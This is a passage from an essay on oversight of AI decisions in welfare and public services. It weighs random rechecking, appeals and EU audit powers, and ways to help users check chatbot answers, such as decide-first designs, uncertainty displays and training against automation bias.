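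Random rechecking deters bribery if an official expects to lose more from being caught than he gains. If an override earns him a 2,000-rupee bribe and he would lose a job worth 200,000 rupees to him if caught, rechecking just over 1% of his decisions should be enough. Weak enforcement raises that share. If inspectors recognise only half of the decisions made for bribes and the government punishes one in five of those they find, it would have to recheck more than 10%.

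Rechecking also measures the model's errors. If 10% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of the true rate. Inspectors can test whether reviewers notice the model's mistakes by adding a few invented applications with known answers, including some the model gets wrong. They should also take extra samples from groups the model may treat badly, such as the people with unusual surnames.

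Appeals can't replace this. Green observes that people have to request human review themselves after the harm has happened, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so. If 10% of people wrongly refused a benefit appeal, and the appeal body gets 80% of those cases right, appeals correct only 8% of the errors. Appeals still matter a great deal to the people they help, especially if they keep the benefit while they wait.

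An audit may depend heavily on other institutions, as the EU's new inspection powers show. Under the regulation, the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can enter a company's premises, copy records, appoint outside experts and order the company to give it access to a system. If the company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the office, with the police if necessary. Courts can review the office's decisions, and a company that refuses to cooperate faces fines. Amnesty International had none of these powers when it tried to audit Samagra Vedika. A country whose courts are not independent could adopt the same regulation and might still not get a working audit.

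If a weak government could manage only one of these arrangements, I would choose random rechecking by a body outside the ministry that runs the system. It finds errors nobody has complained about, checks the reviewers as well as the model, and produces the figures the government ought to publish. The inspectors could be corrupt too. Sending some of the same cases to a university or a charity, without telling the inspectors which ones, would make it harder to bribe them for a favourable result.

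Some governments can't or won't allow even that. They could still use AI to tell people about their rights, but they have a weak case for letting it decide who gets a benefit.

### Helping users to check for themselves

When someone asks a chatbot about her pension, usually nobody else reviews the answer. Developers can try to get her to check it herself by asking her to think first, showing her how uncertain the answer is, or training her. All three work less well when she has nothing to check the answer against.

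Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance, according to research by Buçinca and others cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*. But people like and trust such designs less than ones that show the answer at once. A company that makes its chatbot more demanding may lose users to one that doesn't, so this measure probably needs a regulator to require it or a public body to adopt it in its own service. Without either, it will mostly be used in workplaces where an employer can insist on it. Users also need some basis for a first answer, which a nurse making a provisional diagnosis has and a widow who has never seen the pension rules does not.

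Displaying an AI's uncertainty could save people from checking everything. In the earlier example, the trader's AI was right 80% of the time, and her afternoon of checking caught half of the errors but lost her 5 points of accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time on half of her questions and 65% on the other half, and it shows her which are which, she does best to check only the second half. Her average result, after subtracting the points lost to checking, is then 86.25 points, compared with 85 if she checks everything and 80 if she checks nothing.

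The benefit disappears if the display is wrong. If the developer tested the display on American questions and it shows "95% certain" for every answer, she will skip every check and be back at 80. Somebody has to compare the stated certainty with correct answers in the user's own language and country, and African statistics show how necessary this can be. A small country may lack the experts or records to do this, and a foreign developer may not bother.

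More explanation is a poor substitute because it increases people's trust in wrong recommendations. Green also cites research in which making a model more transparent made people worse at spotting its mistakes. A fluent explanation probably reassures people who can't judge whether it's correct.

Green cites research that found training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system's output. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Training requires teachers who understand how these systems fail locally, and it has to be repeated as the systems change.

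Governments also differ in how much training they are willing to require. The EU used to require organisations that provide or use AI to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the 2026 regulation, they need only take measures to support its development, because the stricter duty was a burden, particularly on smaller firms. If such a duty is too burdensome for a rich bloc with well-funded regulators, poorer countries are unlikely to enforce one. Many of them could do more for users by publishing the rules for pensions, land and loans in the languages people speak, and by answering calls from people who want to check what a chatbot told them.
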